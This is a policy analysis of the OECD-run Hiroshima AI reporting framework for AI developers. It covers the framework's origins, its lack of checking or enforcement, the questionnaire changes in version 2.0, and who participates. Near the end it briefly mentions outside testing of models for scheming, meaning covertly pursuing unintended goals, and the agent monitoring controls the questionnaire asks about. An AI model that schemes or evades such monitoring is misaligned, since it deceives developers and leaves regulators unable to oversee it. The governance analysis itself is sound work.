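# International reporting frameworks for frontier AI developers and the limits of coordinated monitoring

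## From shared AI principles to company reports

Under an international reporting framework for AI, companies in several countries answer the same questions about how they test their AI systems, guard them against theft and misuse, and respond when something goes wrong. The main example is the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (the Hiroshima framework), a voluntary questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run since February 2025. When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it described the framework as the only international scheme in which organisations report on their work towards trustworthy AI.

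Such reports matter most for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies hold much of the information governments want about the models, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests run before release. Governments can request this information or require it by law. The Hiroshima framework is a joint request by several governments. Companies also made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the European Union and some US states have made reporting a legal duty.

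The questionnaire comes at the end of a series of texts that governments have agreed since 2019. All of them are soft law, meaning rules that carry political weight but no legal penalty.

### The OECD, the G7 and the AI Principles

The OECD is an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, including the United States, Japan, Korea, the United Kingdom and most EU countries, but not China or India. Member governments make its decisions in specialised committees and in a Council where every member has a seat. A permanent staff, the Secretariat, supports them.

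The G7 is smaller and more loosely organized. *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (Crouse, 2023) lists its members as the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, together with the European Union. One country holds the presidency each year and hosts the meetings: Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The G7 can agree on a text at a summit, but it has no permanent staff to run a questionnaire year after year, which probably explains why it took its plans for one to the OECD.

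The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe a Recommendation as a political commitment, with an expectation that adhering governments "will do their best to implement" its principles. A government that adheres and then does nothing breaks no treaty and pays no fine, though it may be embarrassed.

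The OECD AI Principles are a Recommendation of this kind. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to do the preparatory work, and the Council adopted the text on 22 May 2019. The following month the leaders of the G20, which includes countries outside the OECD such as China and India, welcomed principles drawn from it. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) counted 46 adherents as of December 2023: its 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

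Half of the text concerns government policy, with recommendations on research funding, the digital ecosystem, regulation, skills and international co-operation. The other half concerns the conduct of "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active role in an AI system's life, from design to retirement. It contains five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
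- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The last three principles are the most relevant to company reporting. Under the transparency principle, AI actors "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems", which includes giving meaningful information about what a system can and cannot do. Under the robustness principle, systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and should "not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks". Under the accountability principle, AI actors "should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the other principles. Qualifiers such as "appropriate to the context" appear throughout, and the text has no test for when a risk becomes unreasonable.

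Only governments can adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, and no company has signed it. Its operative paragraphs recommend that adherents promote and implement the five principles, but merely "call on" AI actors to do the same. A frontier developer headquartered in an adhering country has therefore made no commitment under the OECD Principles, although its government has.

The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). In a larger revision on 3 May 2024, it added passages on misinformation, uses outside a system's intended purpose, environmental sustainability and responsible business conduct, and spelled out what information AI actors should provide. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or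 safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Finally, it expanded the provisions on traceability and risk management and moved them into the accountability principle.

### From Hiroshima to a questionnaire

The G7 also responded to generative AI. In their communiqué from the May 2023 Hiroshima summit, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI process, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that runs practical AI projects. On 7 September 2023, the G7 digital ministers endorsed an OECD stocktaking of generative AI's risks and opportunities and sent it to the leaders. On 30 October, the leaders welcomed the Hiroshima Guiding Principles and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, and called on developers of advanced AI systems to commit to the Code.

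The Guiding Principles are the shorter statement; CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a resource page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, describes them as an 11-point companion to the Code. The detail is in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which its drafters present as building on the OECD AI Principles. It has 11 actions for organisations to take:

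1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and deployment, using both internal and independent external testing.
2. After release, find and fix vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Publicly report each system's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
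5. Develop, implement and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, including protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
7. Where technically feasible, deploy watermarks or similar means for users to identify AI-generated content.
8. Prioritise research into, and investment in, ways to reduce societal, safety and security risks.
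9. Prioritise systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Take appropriate measures over data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action is the most substantial. It lists risks that developers should pay attention to: systems that could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The 2019 Principles contain no such list. The wording is softer elsewhere, and under the last two actions organisations "are encouraged" to do most of what is listed. The introduction comes close to prohibiting organisations from developing or deploying systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human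 rights", but the drafters set no threshold for "substantial" and named nobody to apply one.

The G7 governments also framed the Code as a stopgap, for use while governments work out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. In it, they promised to develop proposals, in consultation with the OECD and others, for "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable".

The G7 digital ministers endorsed the full Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December 2023. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* treats the endorsement as a milestone in international alignment. The ministers met again in Trento on 15 March 2024, under the Italian presidency. In paragraph 53 of the Trento Declaration, they looked forward, with the OECD's support, to "mechanisms to monitor the application of the Code of Conduct" by organisations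 that commit to it voluntarily. A G7 working group then called on the OECD to identify and develop such mechanisms.

By the leaders' summit in Apulia that June, the planned "monitoring mechanism" had become a "reporting framework". Monitoring could have meant interviews with staff, visits, or comparison of companies' claims with outside test results. A reporting framework is about the lightest form of monitoring available, because the company supplies all the information.

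The OECD wrote a first draft after months of work with G7 governments and experts from business, academia, civil society and research institutes, then piloted it. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), a summary by the Italian presidency, dates the pilot from 9 July to 6 September 2024, while the G7 (2024) ministers' joint statement from Cernobbio gives the start date as 19 July. Twenty organisations took part, from Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Half of those countries are outside the G7, and neither France nor Italy is on the list.

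The participants ranged from large multinational technology companies and other developers of advanced AI to start-ups, universities, research institutes and firms that audit AI systems or check their compliance with rules. The OECD collected their comments and showed the results to G7 members on 18 September. Survey designers ordinarily ask future respondents whether a questionnaire works, but doing so here also gave some of the companies under scrutiny a say in the questions, and they had good reason to prefer easy ones.

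The G7 planned to spend the last months of 2024 comparing the draft with existing AI reporting schemes, cutting whatever duplicated them, and having an online form designed. It also wanted a "brand", a public label for participating organisations. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says on its page *Reporting Framework* that the framework launched on 7 February 2025 and that the first responses, from 19 companies, were published in April. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, says the launch took place at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting held in Paris that February.

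### What happens to accountability on the way

The texts narrow from the 2019 principles to the current questionnaire. Accountability is a good principle to trace through them, because a company's report on itself is supposed to serve it.

The OECD Principles set out the broadest version of accountability, in which every AI actor is accountable, according to its role, for whether the system works properly. Since the 2024 revision, the principle has also included systematic risk management at every phase of a system's life and traceability, which means keeping track of datasets, processes and decisions well enough to analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. The principle doesn't specify whether a developer owes its explanation to users, a regulator, a court or nobody in particular.

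The Code dates from October 2023 and so was based on the older text, in which traceability and risk management were outside the accountability principle. The Code still includes both. Under action 1, developers "should seek to enable traceability". Under action 3, they should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, to contribute to accountability. Under action 5, they should have "accountability and governance processes" for risk, "where feasible", and should make sure staff know their duties.

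The G7 Code is more precise than the OECD Principles, so an outsider can now name the documents that ought to exist, such as a transparency report for each major model and a published governance policy, and look for them. But the Principles make a developer accountable for how its system functions, while action 5 of the Code makes it accountable for having a process. The Code also covers far fewer actors, since the G7 wrote it for organisations developing the most advanced systems, and it omits the OECD's phrase about responses to inquiry.

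The last step is for the organisation to fill in a form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. Section 4, which covers action 5 among others, includes question 21 on how the organisation has embedded AI risk management in its governance. The respondent ticks boxes for the bodies involved: the board of directors, executives, senior management, a governance committee, an independent advisory body. In question 21.A, it describes in its own words which bodies advise and which decide, who has "final accountability for AI risk-related decisions", and how often it reviews its policies.

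A company can fully answer question 21.A by writing that an internal safety committee advises, the chief executive makes the final decision and the board reviews the policy every year. This is more concrete than anything in the 2019 text, and a legislator who reads it after an accident knows who decided to release the model. But the company doesn't have to disclose whether the committee has ever opposed a release, whether the chief executive overruled it, or what happens to a chief executive who decides badly. In question 2.A, the OECD comes somewhat closer to these matters by asking who has authority to deploy a model, on what evidence and with which approvals. That question is also about procedure, however, and a company can describe an excellent procedure even if it failed to follow it last month.

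Some narrowing was unavoidable in turning shared principles into company reports. Asking a company whether it is accountable reveals little. A claim that a particular body has the final say is more useful because it could be shown to be false, but someone has to check it.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a restaurant has to keep its fridge below five degrees. Every morning the cook logs the temperature, and once a month the town collects the logs. This is monitoring, which means collecting information on whether someone is following a commitment. An inspector who arrives with her own thermometer is doing verification, which means someone other than the reporter checks that the reported information is true. Enforcement is when the town fines the restaurant for a warm fridge, an empty log or an invented number.

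A town can collect fridge temperature logs, inspect restaurants or issue fines without doing the other two. If it only collects logs, it will learn a lot about honest restaurants and notice which ones stop reporting, but it cannot tell whether a fridge is cold or the cook just writes "four" every day out of habit. An inspector who cannot issue fines is still useful, since diners can read her findings and eat elsewhere. Fines without inspection are the worst combination, because they punish cooks who admit to a warm fridge, and the rest learn not to admit it.

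The G7 governments promised monitoring in the Code and again in paragraph 53 of the text they agreed at Trento. The OECD's rules do use the word "verify", but for something narrower than inspection. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that the Secretariat confirms that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

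Other arrangements for getting information from AI developers differ from this one in legal force, membership and subject. A reader can tell little about how any of them works from a label such as "monitoring" or "transparency", but can compare them by asking five questions.

- Who reports? A voluntary scheme collects reports only from volunteers, and the developers of most interest may not be among them.
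- Who checks? It could be a regulator, other governments, outside researchers or nobody, and a checker without access to the company's models and records can test only part of what the company claims.
- What follows from a false report, and what from a missing one? These need separate answers, because anyone can notice a missing report, while a false one can stand for years.
- Who pays? Checking takes skilled people and time, and whoever funds the work can usually also shrink it.
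- Who decides what is published? The reporting company may choose, or a secretariat, or a group of states in which each can object to a sentence it dislikes.

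## How the Hiroshima reporting framework works and how it is enforced

Suppose a company in Vancouver trains its own large language models and wants to report under the Hiroshima framework. No government has told it to. Whether it may take part depends on where it is based, whatever it builds. Under the version 1 rules, the OECD accepted organisations from any jurisdiction that met at least one of these conditions:

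- It is a member of the OECD.
- It is a member of the Global Partnership on AI.
- It adheres to the OECD AI Principles.

Canada is an OECD member, so the company qualifies. Organisations from countries outside the OECD can qualify under the other two conditions. India had met neither of the OECD conditions by December 2023, but the Indian IT firm Infosys has filed reports, presumably because India belongs to the Global Partnership.

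The OECD mentioned no change to these conditions when it launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. Three weeks later, its question-and-answer page still had the heading "Pilot" and listed the same rules on accuracy, checks, publication and removal as for version 1. The OECD seems to have rewritten the framework's questions without changing the procedure.

### From the form to the website

The company fills in an online form. Its legal, security and research staff can draft answers in a Word copy, but the OECD accepts only the online version. In its instructions for the 2.0 pilot, the OECD estimated that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can find the information and coordinate its answers. The seven themes are the same in both versions:

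| Theme | Questions in version 1 | Numbered questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 6 |
| Managing risks and securing information | 8 | 8 |
| Public reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 5 |
| Labelling and tracing AI-generated content | 2 | 2 |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 2 |
| Benefits to society | 4 | 2 |
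| Total | 39 | 31 |

Most of the numbered questions in version 2.0 have sub-questions, so the new form is longer than the total suggests.

The company must also attest that its answers are accurate "to the best of their knowledge at the time of submission". Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* ended with a checkbox for this. The Word copy of version 2.0 has no such box, but the OECD kept the requirement in its questions and answers. The attestation covers only what the company knows when it files, so it does not promise that the answers will remain true.

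The Secretariat then makes its three checks, on jurisdiction, completeness and working links, and leaves the substance of the answers alone.

Even these checks are easy to pass, since "not applicable" counts as an answer. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that several organisations used that answer repeatedly in the first round and that a third of the reports relied heavily on links to outside pages. A linked policy may change after the check, and the OECD has not committed to checking again.

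The OECD goes further in the current disclaimer on the reports page than in the questions and answers, saying that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions" before publication. This is compatible with the three checks only if they concern a report's form and not its content. The company is "solely responsible" for what it submits and confirms that it has obtained the necessary internal approvals. In an earlier disclaimer, the OECD only made organisations responsible for accuracy and told them to leave out confidential data.

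After the checks, the OECD publishes the full report under the company's name. This helps outside researchers, who see what governments see, but it also limits what a frontier developer will write. If the Vancouver company finds that an unreleased model can help users break into banks, and considers that finding confidential, it will leave it out of the report. The OECD can ask for additional information that it will not publish, but it has not explained when it would do so or which governments would see the answer.

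### The brand and annual renewal

The OECD publicly lists organisations that commit to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and complete the questionnaire. The list carries the HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) brand and shows each organisation's name and logo with its report. On the brand page of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the emblem combines a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots in the shape of a neural network.

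The OECD states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices or AI systems nor certifies that it complies with the Code. If one of two AI suppliers displays the brand's emblem, a bank choosing between them can conclude only that this supplier has completed the reporting form.

To keep its place, the Vancouver company must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months. The OECD may also ask for complementary submissions in between, perhaps after a serious accident. But the OECD described the annual duty more mildly when it announced version 2.0. In its launch note, the OECD (2026) wrote that organisations "are invited to update their reports annually", and it used nearly the same words in its press release.

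### When a company breaks its word

Removal from the brand page is the only penalty in the framework's rules. The OECD may delist an organisation on any of four grounds:

- It turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed the questionnaire in over a year.
- It has not answered a request for a complementary submission in time.
- It has acted out of line with its report, or has provided information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

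The Secretariat can establish from its own records that an address is ineligible, a report has expired or a request has gone unanswered. But showing that a company's actions were inconsistent with its report requires someone to find out what the company did.

Suppose the Vancouver company reports in April that it releases a model only after an outside laboratory has tested it for dangerous cyber capabilities and an internal safety committee has approved the results. In October a competitor announces a better model, and the company releases its own early. In December a former engineer gives a newspaper internal emails showing that the outside tests had not begun when the model was released.

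Anyone could raise the matter with the OECD, including the engineer, the newspaper, a competitor, a researcher or a government. But the rules include no complaints procedure, so there is no deadline for a reply and the complainant has no right to see the company's response. The framework would not protect the engineer either.

It is also unclear who would decide to delist an organisation. The OECD allows delisting when "it is found" that an organisation acted out of line with its submission, but doesn't specify who makes that finding. The Secretariat is the obvious candidate because it runs the website. But its staff work for the member governments, and the Canadian government might object to an international body accusing one of Canada's leading companies of breaking its word. The governments could instead decide themselves, plausibly through the G7 working group that oversaw the drafting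 of the framework, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Other governments would then be ruling on a Canadian company, knowing that their own companies could later face the same process.

The rules set no standard of proof. The OECD could ask the company for a complementary submission and for unpublished documents. If the company ignored the request for that submission past the deadline, the OECD could delist it for that alone, without determining what happened in October. A company with competent lawyers would answer, perhaps by saying that the safety committee had approved an exception or that an internal test had served the same purpose. The Secretariat would then have to assess the substance of the report, which it declines to do when the report first arrives.

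The complaint would also have to rely on the part of the last ground that covers conduct contradicting a company's report. The company's statement may well have been true in April, in which case it gave accurate information to the best of its knowledge. Its conduct in October still contradicted its report, which is enough under the OECD's wording, without proof that the company lied.

If the company had instead written in April that it uses outside testing "where appropriate", releasing the model without outside tests would hardly contradict that statement. So a company that describes its safeguards precisely runs a small risk of delisting that a vague one avoids, which discourages the precise answers the framework should encourage.

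If the OECD delisted the company, it would remove the company's name and logo from a web page. The rules do not mention taking down the company's report. The company would pay no fine and could keep selling its models in every country where it already sells them. A news story about the delisting might hurt it more, though in this case the newspaper has already published the emails.

Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large buyers count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. Losing the brand through delisting could then reduce a company's sales, which would make the penalty larger. A national authority might also treat a false public report as deceptive advertising if its law allows, but that would be a state enforcing its own law, not the OECD enforcing the framework.

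### Expired reports

There is no sign that the OECD has ever delisted anyone. It mentions no delisting in its launch note or press release for version 2.0, or on the framework's main pages. This is weak evidence because the rules do not require it to announce delistings.

The reports page is more informative. By the end of November 2026 it had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Nine of the organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again:

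- ABEJA, Preferred Networks and SoftBank, from Japan
- Amazon and West Lake, from the United States
- ai21, from Israel
- KYP.ai, from Germany
- Milestone, from Denmark
- TELUS Digital, from Canada

The most recent of their reports, ABEJA's, was from 18 November 2025, so all nine were more than 12 months old. They were still online among the others, with no note that they had expired. TELUS filed a new report in 2026, which may explain why TELUS Digital did not. In May, the OECD listed five of the nine (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) among the organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0.

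An old report still being available doesn't prove that the OECD still lists the company that wrote it under the brand. Old reports are also worth keeping because they show readers how a company's answers change. But if the OECD has removed any of the nine from the brand page, it has not publicized the removal.

Many of the organisations that did renew were late too. Microsoft's and OpenAI's first reports are dated 15 April 2025, and the OECD lists their next ones under the third quarter of 2026. If they filed in that quarter, both took more than 14 months. Six others (Data Privacy and AI, Fujitsu, NEC, Rakuten, Salesforce and TELUS) also have a report from spring 2025 and their next from the third quarter of 2026.

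The change of questionnaire is a reasonable excuse for companies that had not updated their reports within twelve months. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, new reports had to arrive by 1 September 2026 to count in its next analysis, and a company had little reason to file in April on a form that was about to be replaced. In any case, nobody seems to have treated the twelfth month as a deadline. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications still counted all 25 organisations as taking part on 1 May 2026 in its guide for prospective participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), although several of their reports were by then more than a year old.

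A missed renewal is about the easiest breach to detect, since it only requires checking a date. If the OECD doesn't act on one, it seems unlikely to delist a company over disputed emails.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD rewrote the questionnaire mainly to attract more participants. Twenty-five organisations reported in the first year, a total that *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade magazine Alliancy, called modest. At the launch of version 2.0, OECD Deputy Secretary-General Yasushi Masaki said the changes should encourage small, medium-sized and micro enterprises with fewer resources to take part. The OECD had tested the new form with organisations from seven countries.

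The most visible change in version 2.0 is that organisations usually tick items on a list and then add text, whereas version 1 gave them an empty box for nearly every question. Question 2, for example, lists 17 ways of finding and evaluating risks, including internal red teaming (staff attack the system to find its weaknesses), red teaming by independent outsiders, public benchmarks and incident reports. Organisations must also say whether any national AI safety institute is involved.

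Checkbox answers are much easier to compare than narrative ones. If one frontier developer ticks the box for independent red teaming and its competitor leaves it empty, a reader can see the difference in seconds. In the first round, the reader would have had to search reports of 9 to 60 pages, where an omission might have meant that the company did no such testing or that nobody thought to mention it.

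However, an organisation can tick the same box whether it had one consultant working for an afternoon or 50 specialists working for three months. The OECD's form has fields throughout for the "tools" and "metrics" that an organisation uses, but a company can name a benchmark there without giving its model's score. Bogen and colleagues had asked for quantitative measurements, and for organisations to disclose whether an independent auditor had examined any part of the report. The new form has no question about audits of the report itself.

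Version 2.0 is more specific about severe risks. In version 1, the OECD asked how an organisation defines or classifies risks "such as unreasonable risks". In question 1.A, it now asks how the organisation sets the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable unless reduced. Respondents may add examples of situations in which their own models could pose such a risk. Frontier developers' answers could be useful, since an outsider can later compare a published threshold with a published test result. But each company in effect defines "unreasonable" for itself, and a company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead.

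Version 1 already had a question about working with others to reduce systemic risk, meaning risk that spreads through the economy or society. In version 2.0, question 6 instead covers "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts" and includes a table where the organisation ticks which outside groups it works with. The term "systemic risks" still appears in question 15.A, in an option about what a company's public documents contain.

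The questions on agents are new. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, for example by running software or sending messages. Version 1 had no question about them. In question 14, the OECD asks whether an organisation develops or deploys agents, and in 14.A which controls it applies:

- limits on what the agent may do
- human approval or interruption
- monitoring
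- logs of the agent's actions

The respondent can also tick "Not currently implemented", though it would be unusually frank for a frontier developer to publish that answer. Elsewhere, it can report that it can interrupt an agent and withdraw its permissions, or that it tests how several agents interact. If it reports such testing, it must explain how it tests this. For the controls in 14.A, the respondent only has to tick boxes, so a government official can learn that a developer logs its agents' actions, but not whether anyone reads the logs.

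The security questions now have longer lists of possible answers. Version 1 contained an open question about when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all, and how". The new question 8 lists 15 measures to choose from, such as disconnecting the test system from outside networks or restricting its internet access. For model weights, a company can tick a box to say that it stores them in access-controlled environments. It must then describe its main security measures in its own words and may indicate which of them protect its most sensitive assets.

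Lists can also supply respondents with convenient answers. Version 1 required an organisation to explain how it protects copyright-protected content. In question 9.A, it can now tick, as one of its safeguards, training that makes "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". AI companies use this kind of language to argue that training on copyrighted works is lawful. A company that ticks the box states a legal position without disclosing whether it copied a particular author's books.

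The OECD also removed some subjects. Version 1 had a question about reducing "harmful bias" and two about the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The new form has questions about fairness and public benefit but mentions neither harmful bias nor the Goals. The OECD did not explain these changes in its launch note.

### Wide participation against detail

The OECD said in the press release that it wants the framework to reach "beyond large model developers". By November 2026, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea had filed reports using the same form as OpenAI. A firm with eight employees can complete that form only if most of the questions suit a company that small.

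Frontier developers have information that such a firm cannot supply, such as how well an unreleased model performs on tests of bioweapons knowledge, how long outside testers had access to it, or how often a safety committee has delayed a release. The OECD could ask for this information, but most respondents would have to write "not applicable" and might wonder why they were taking part. If the OECD doesn't ask, a frontier developer can complete the form without disclosing any of it.

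In principle the OECD could avoid this by asking different organisations different questions, and version 2.0 partly does so. Each respondent identifies itself as a model developer, an application developer (which builds products on top of models), a deployer (which puts them to use) or something else, and labels show which of these roles each question suits. But the labels are only recommendations, and 21 of the 31 questions carry all three. Only one question, about the sources of training data, is for model developers alone. The OECD also does not separate frontier developers from other companies that train models.

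Bogen and colleagues had suggested a lighter version for organisations that would struggle with the main questionnaire, so that the main one would not have to ask for less. The OECD simplified the main questionnaire instead. The review by Bogen and colleagues deserves some caution, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all reported under the framework, give money to Brookings, and one of the reviewers had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the review appeared. On this point, though, the reviewers recommended that such companies provide more detail.

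Tougher questions could also lead some frontier developers to leave the scheme, which is voluntary. There are only a few of these companies, and if two of them stopped reporting because of a question about failed safety tests, the OECD would also lose their answers to the other 30 questions. Bogen and colleagues also note that companies may resist closer comparison if it exposes gaps in their practices. The OECD can probably get somewhat more information from frontier developers than it does now, but it can't get answers that a company would leave the scheme to avoid giving.

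Broad participation is useful because hospitals, banks and public bodies mostly buy AI from application developers, and they can use these firms' reports to choose a supplier. But the number of reports could double without governments learning anything new about the most capable models.

### Who cannot take part

Some companies cannot report even if they want to. In May 2024 Japan launched the HAIP Friends Group for countries that support the Hiroshima process. The eligibility rules, however, depend on a country's ties to the OECD or the Global Partnership, and joining the Friends Group does not count. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues found that the group had 57 member countries and one region, and that organisations from 13 of those countries could not take part:

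- Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam
- Kenya and Nigeria
- the United Arab Emirates
- Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus

The last three countries belong to the European Union, which adheres to the OECD AI Principles as an institution, but Bogen and colleagues could not say whether this makes organisations in those countries eligible. Indonesia and Thailand were applying to join the OECD, which would settle the question of eligibility for them. The total of 13 may also be out of date, since CAIDP counted 66 countries and regions in the Friends Group by 16 March 2026.

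A developer in Abu Dhabi cannot use the framework to report on a code that its own government supports. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the framework to every member of the Friends Group. A government can also make its developers eligible by adhering to the OECD AI Principles, which countries outside the OECD can do.

Chinese developers are a larger gap. China is not a member of the OECD, had not adhered to the Principles as of December 2023, and does not appear to belong to the Global Partnership, so a company based there is ineligible under the published conditions. The OECD does not define "based in", so a Chinese developer might try to report through a subsidiary in Singapore, which does adhere to the Principles. As of the end of November 2026, the reports page listed no organisation from China or Singapore.

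## What companies have reported under the Hiroshima framework

At the end of November 2026, the OECD's public database contained 60 Hiroshima reports from about 44 organisations, 16 of which had reported in both 2025 and 2026. Of the 25 reports in the first year, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, while no French organisation took part. In 2026 France supplied the most reports, with ten out of 35, followed by Japan with eight, the United States with seven and Canada with four.

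The surge in French participation probably happened because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. If so, a host government can recruit participants when it makes the effort. But no organisation from the United Kingdom or Italy has reported in either year, although both countries belong to the G7 and Italy held the presidency during the pilot.

Most of the French newcomers use AI or build products on top of it. They include Malt, a freelancer marketplace, and Jus Mundi, a legal search service. For governments interested in the most capable models, the total number of reports matters less than which frontier developers have reported.

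### Which frontier developers have reported

Five large American developers reported in 2025: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in April, and Amazon on 31 October. The table compares these reports with the pledges the OECD collected before it launched version 2.0 in May 2026, and with the reports that had appeared by 30 November 2026. Cohere is a Canadian developer, Mistral is French, and xAI is the company Elon Musk founded.

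| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged by May 2026 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |
| Chinese developers | No | No | No |

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 18 April 2025. In a copy of the database from 30 November 2026, the entry with that date lists a country but no organisation. One American entry from the second quarter of 2026 does the same, so it is probably Google's too. The list of pledges is also missing a name where Google would appear alphabetically.

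The pledges poorly predicted which organisations would report. Of the 55 organisations that the OECD named in May, only 20 had a 2026 report in the database by the end of November. The other 35 included Amazon, Mistral, and two large European companies, Capgemini and Zalando. Anthropic filed a report although it was not on the list.

Some of those reports may still arrive. The pledge had no binding deadline, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a staff article of 23 November 2026, invites organisations to submit reports by 15 January 2027 if they want to be included in a forthcoming analysis. Still, a company that pledged in May to fill in a form that takes a few hours, and had not done so by November, has not given it much priority.

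Meta and xAI have neither pledged nor reported. Both are eligible because they are based in the United States, but the OECD has no power to make them explain their absence. Chinese developers are absent because the eligibility rules exclude them. Legislators therefore cannot use Hiroshima reports to compare how these developers and other leading companies test for offensive cyber capabilities.

Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework's development had reported under it by late 2025, according to a review by Bogen and colleagues for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

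### Two answers to the same question

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first reports nine minutes apart on the evening of 15 April 2025. Both used version 1 of the form, which has 39 open questions, so readers can compare their answers directly.

Question 1.c asked how an organisation tests whether a model is fit to move beyond the development stage. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which refers the reader to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in five paragraphs. The following table separates the quite different kinds of statement in those paragraphs. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers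 did not intend.

| Statement | Kind | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o before its launch | Checkable fact | Ask the testers or inspect OpenAI's records |
| OpenAI: METR and Apollo Research tested its o1 model | Checkable fact | Ask either organisation |
| OpenAI: it publishes outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant" | Stated policy | Difficult, because OpenAI decides what is relevant |
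| OpenAI: its testing processes are "rigorous" | Description | No agreed test |
| OpenAI: a web page describes its network of outside testers | Link | Read the page |
| Anthropic: a section of its website covers internal and external risk assessments | Link | Read the page, if it has not changed |

The statement about METR and Apollo Research is probably the most valuable in either answer, because two named organisations could contradict it. The figures for GPT-4o are also specific. OpenAI adds that the testers spoke 45 languages between them, came from 29 countries and had access to versions of the model for several months. But the answer does not give how many hours they worked, the most serious problem they found or what OpenAI changed as a result. GPT-4o was almost a year old when OpenAI filed.

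OpenAI's answer to question 1.a, on how it classifies risks, mostly describes its policy. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before OpenAI deploys it. A model with a "Critical" score needs them before OpenAI develops it further. Someone who knew a model's score and release date could catch OpenAI breaking this commitment. But the answer doesn't say how to measure whether safeguards are sufficient, so OpenAI could argue in most cases that it had complied. Anthropic again answered this question with a link.

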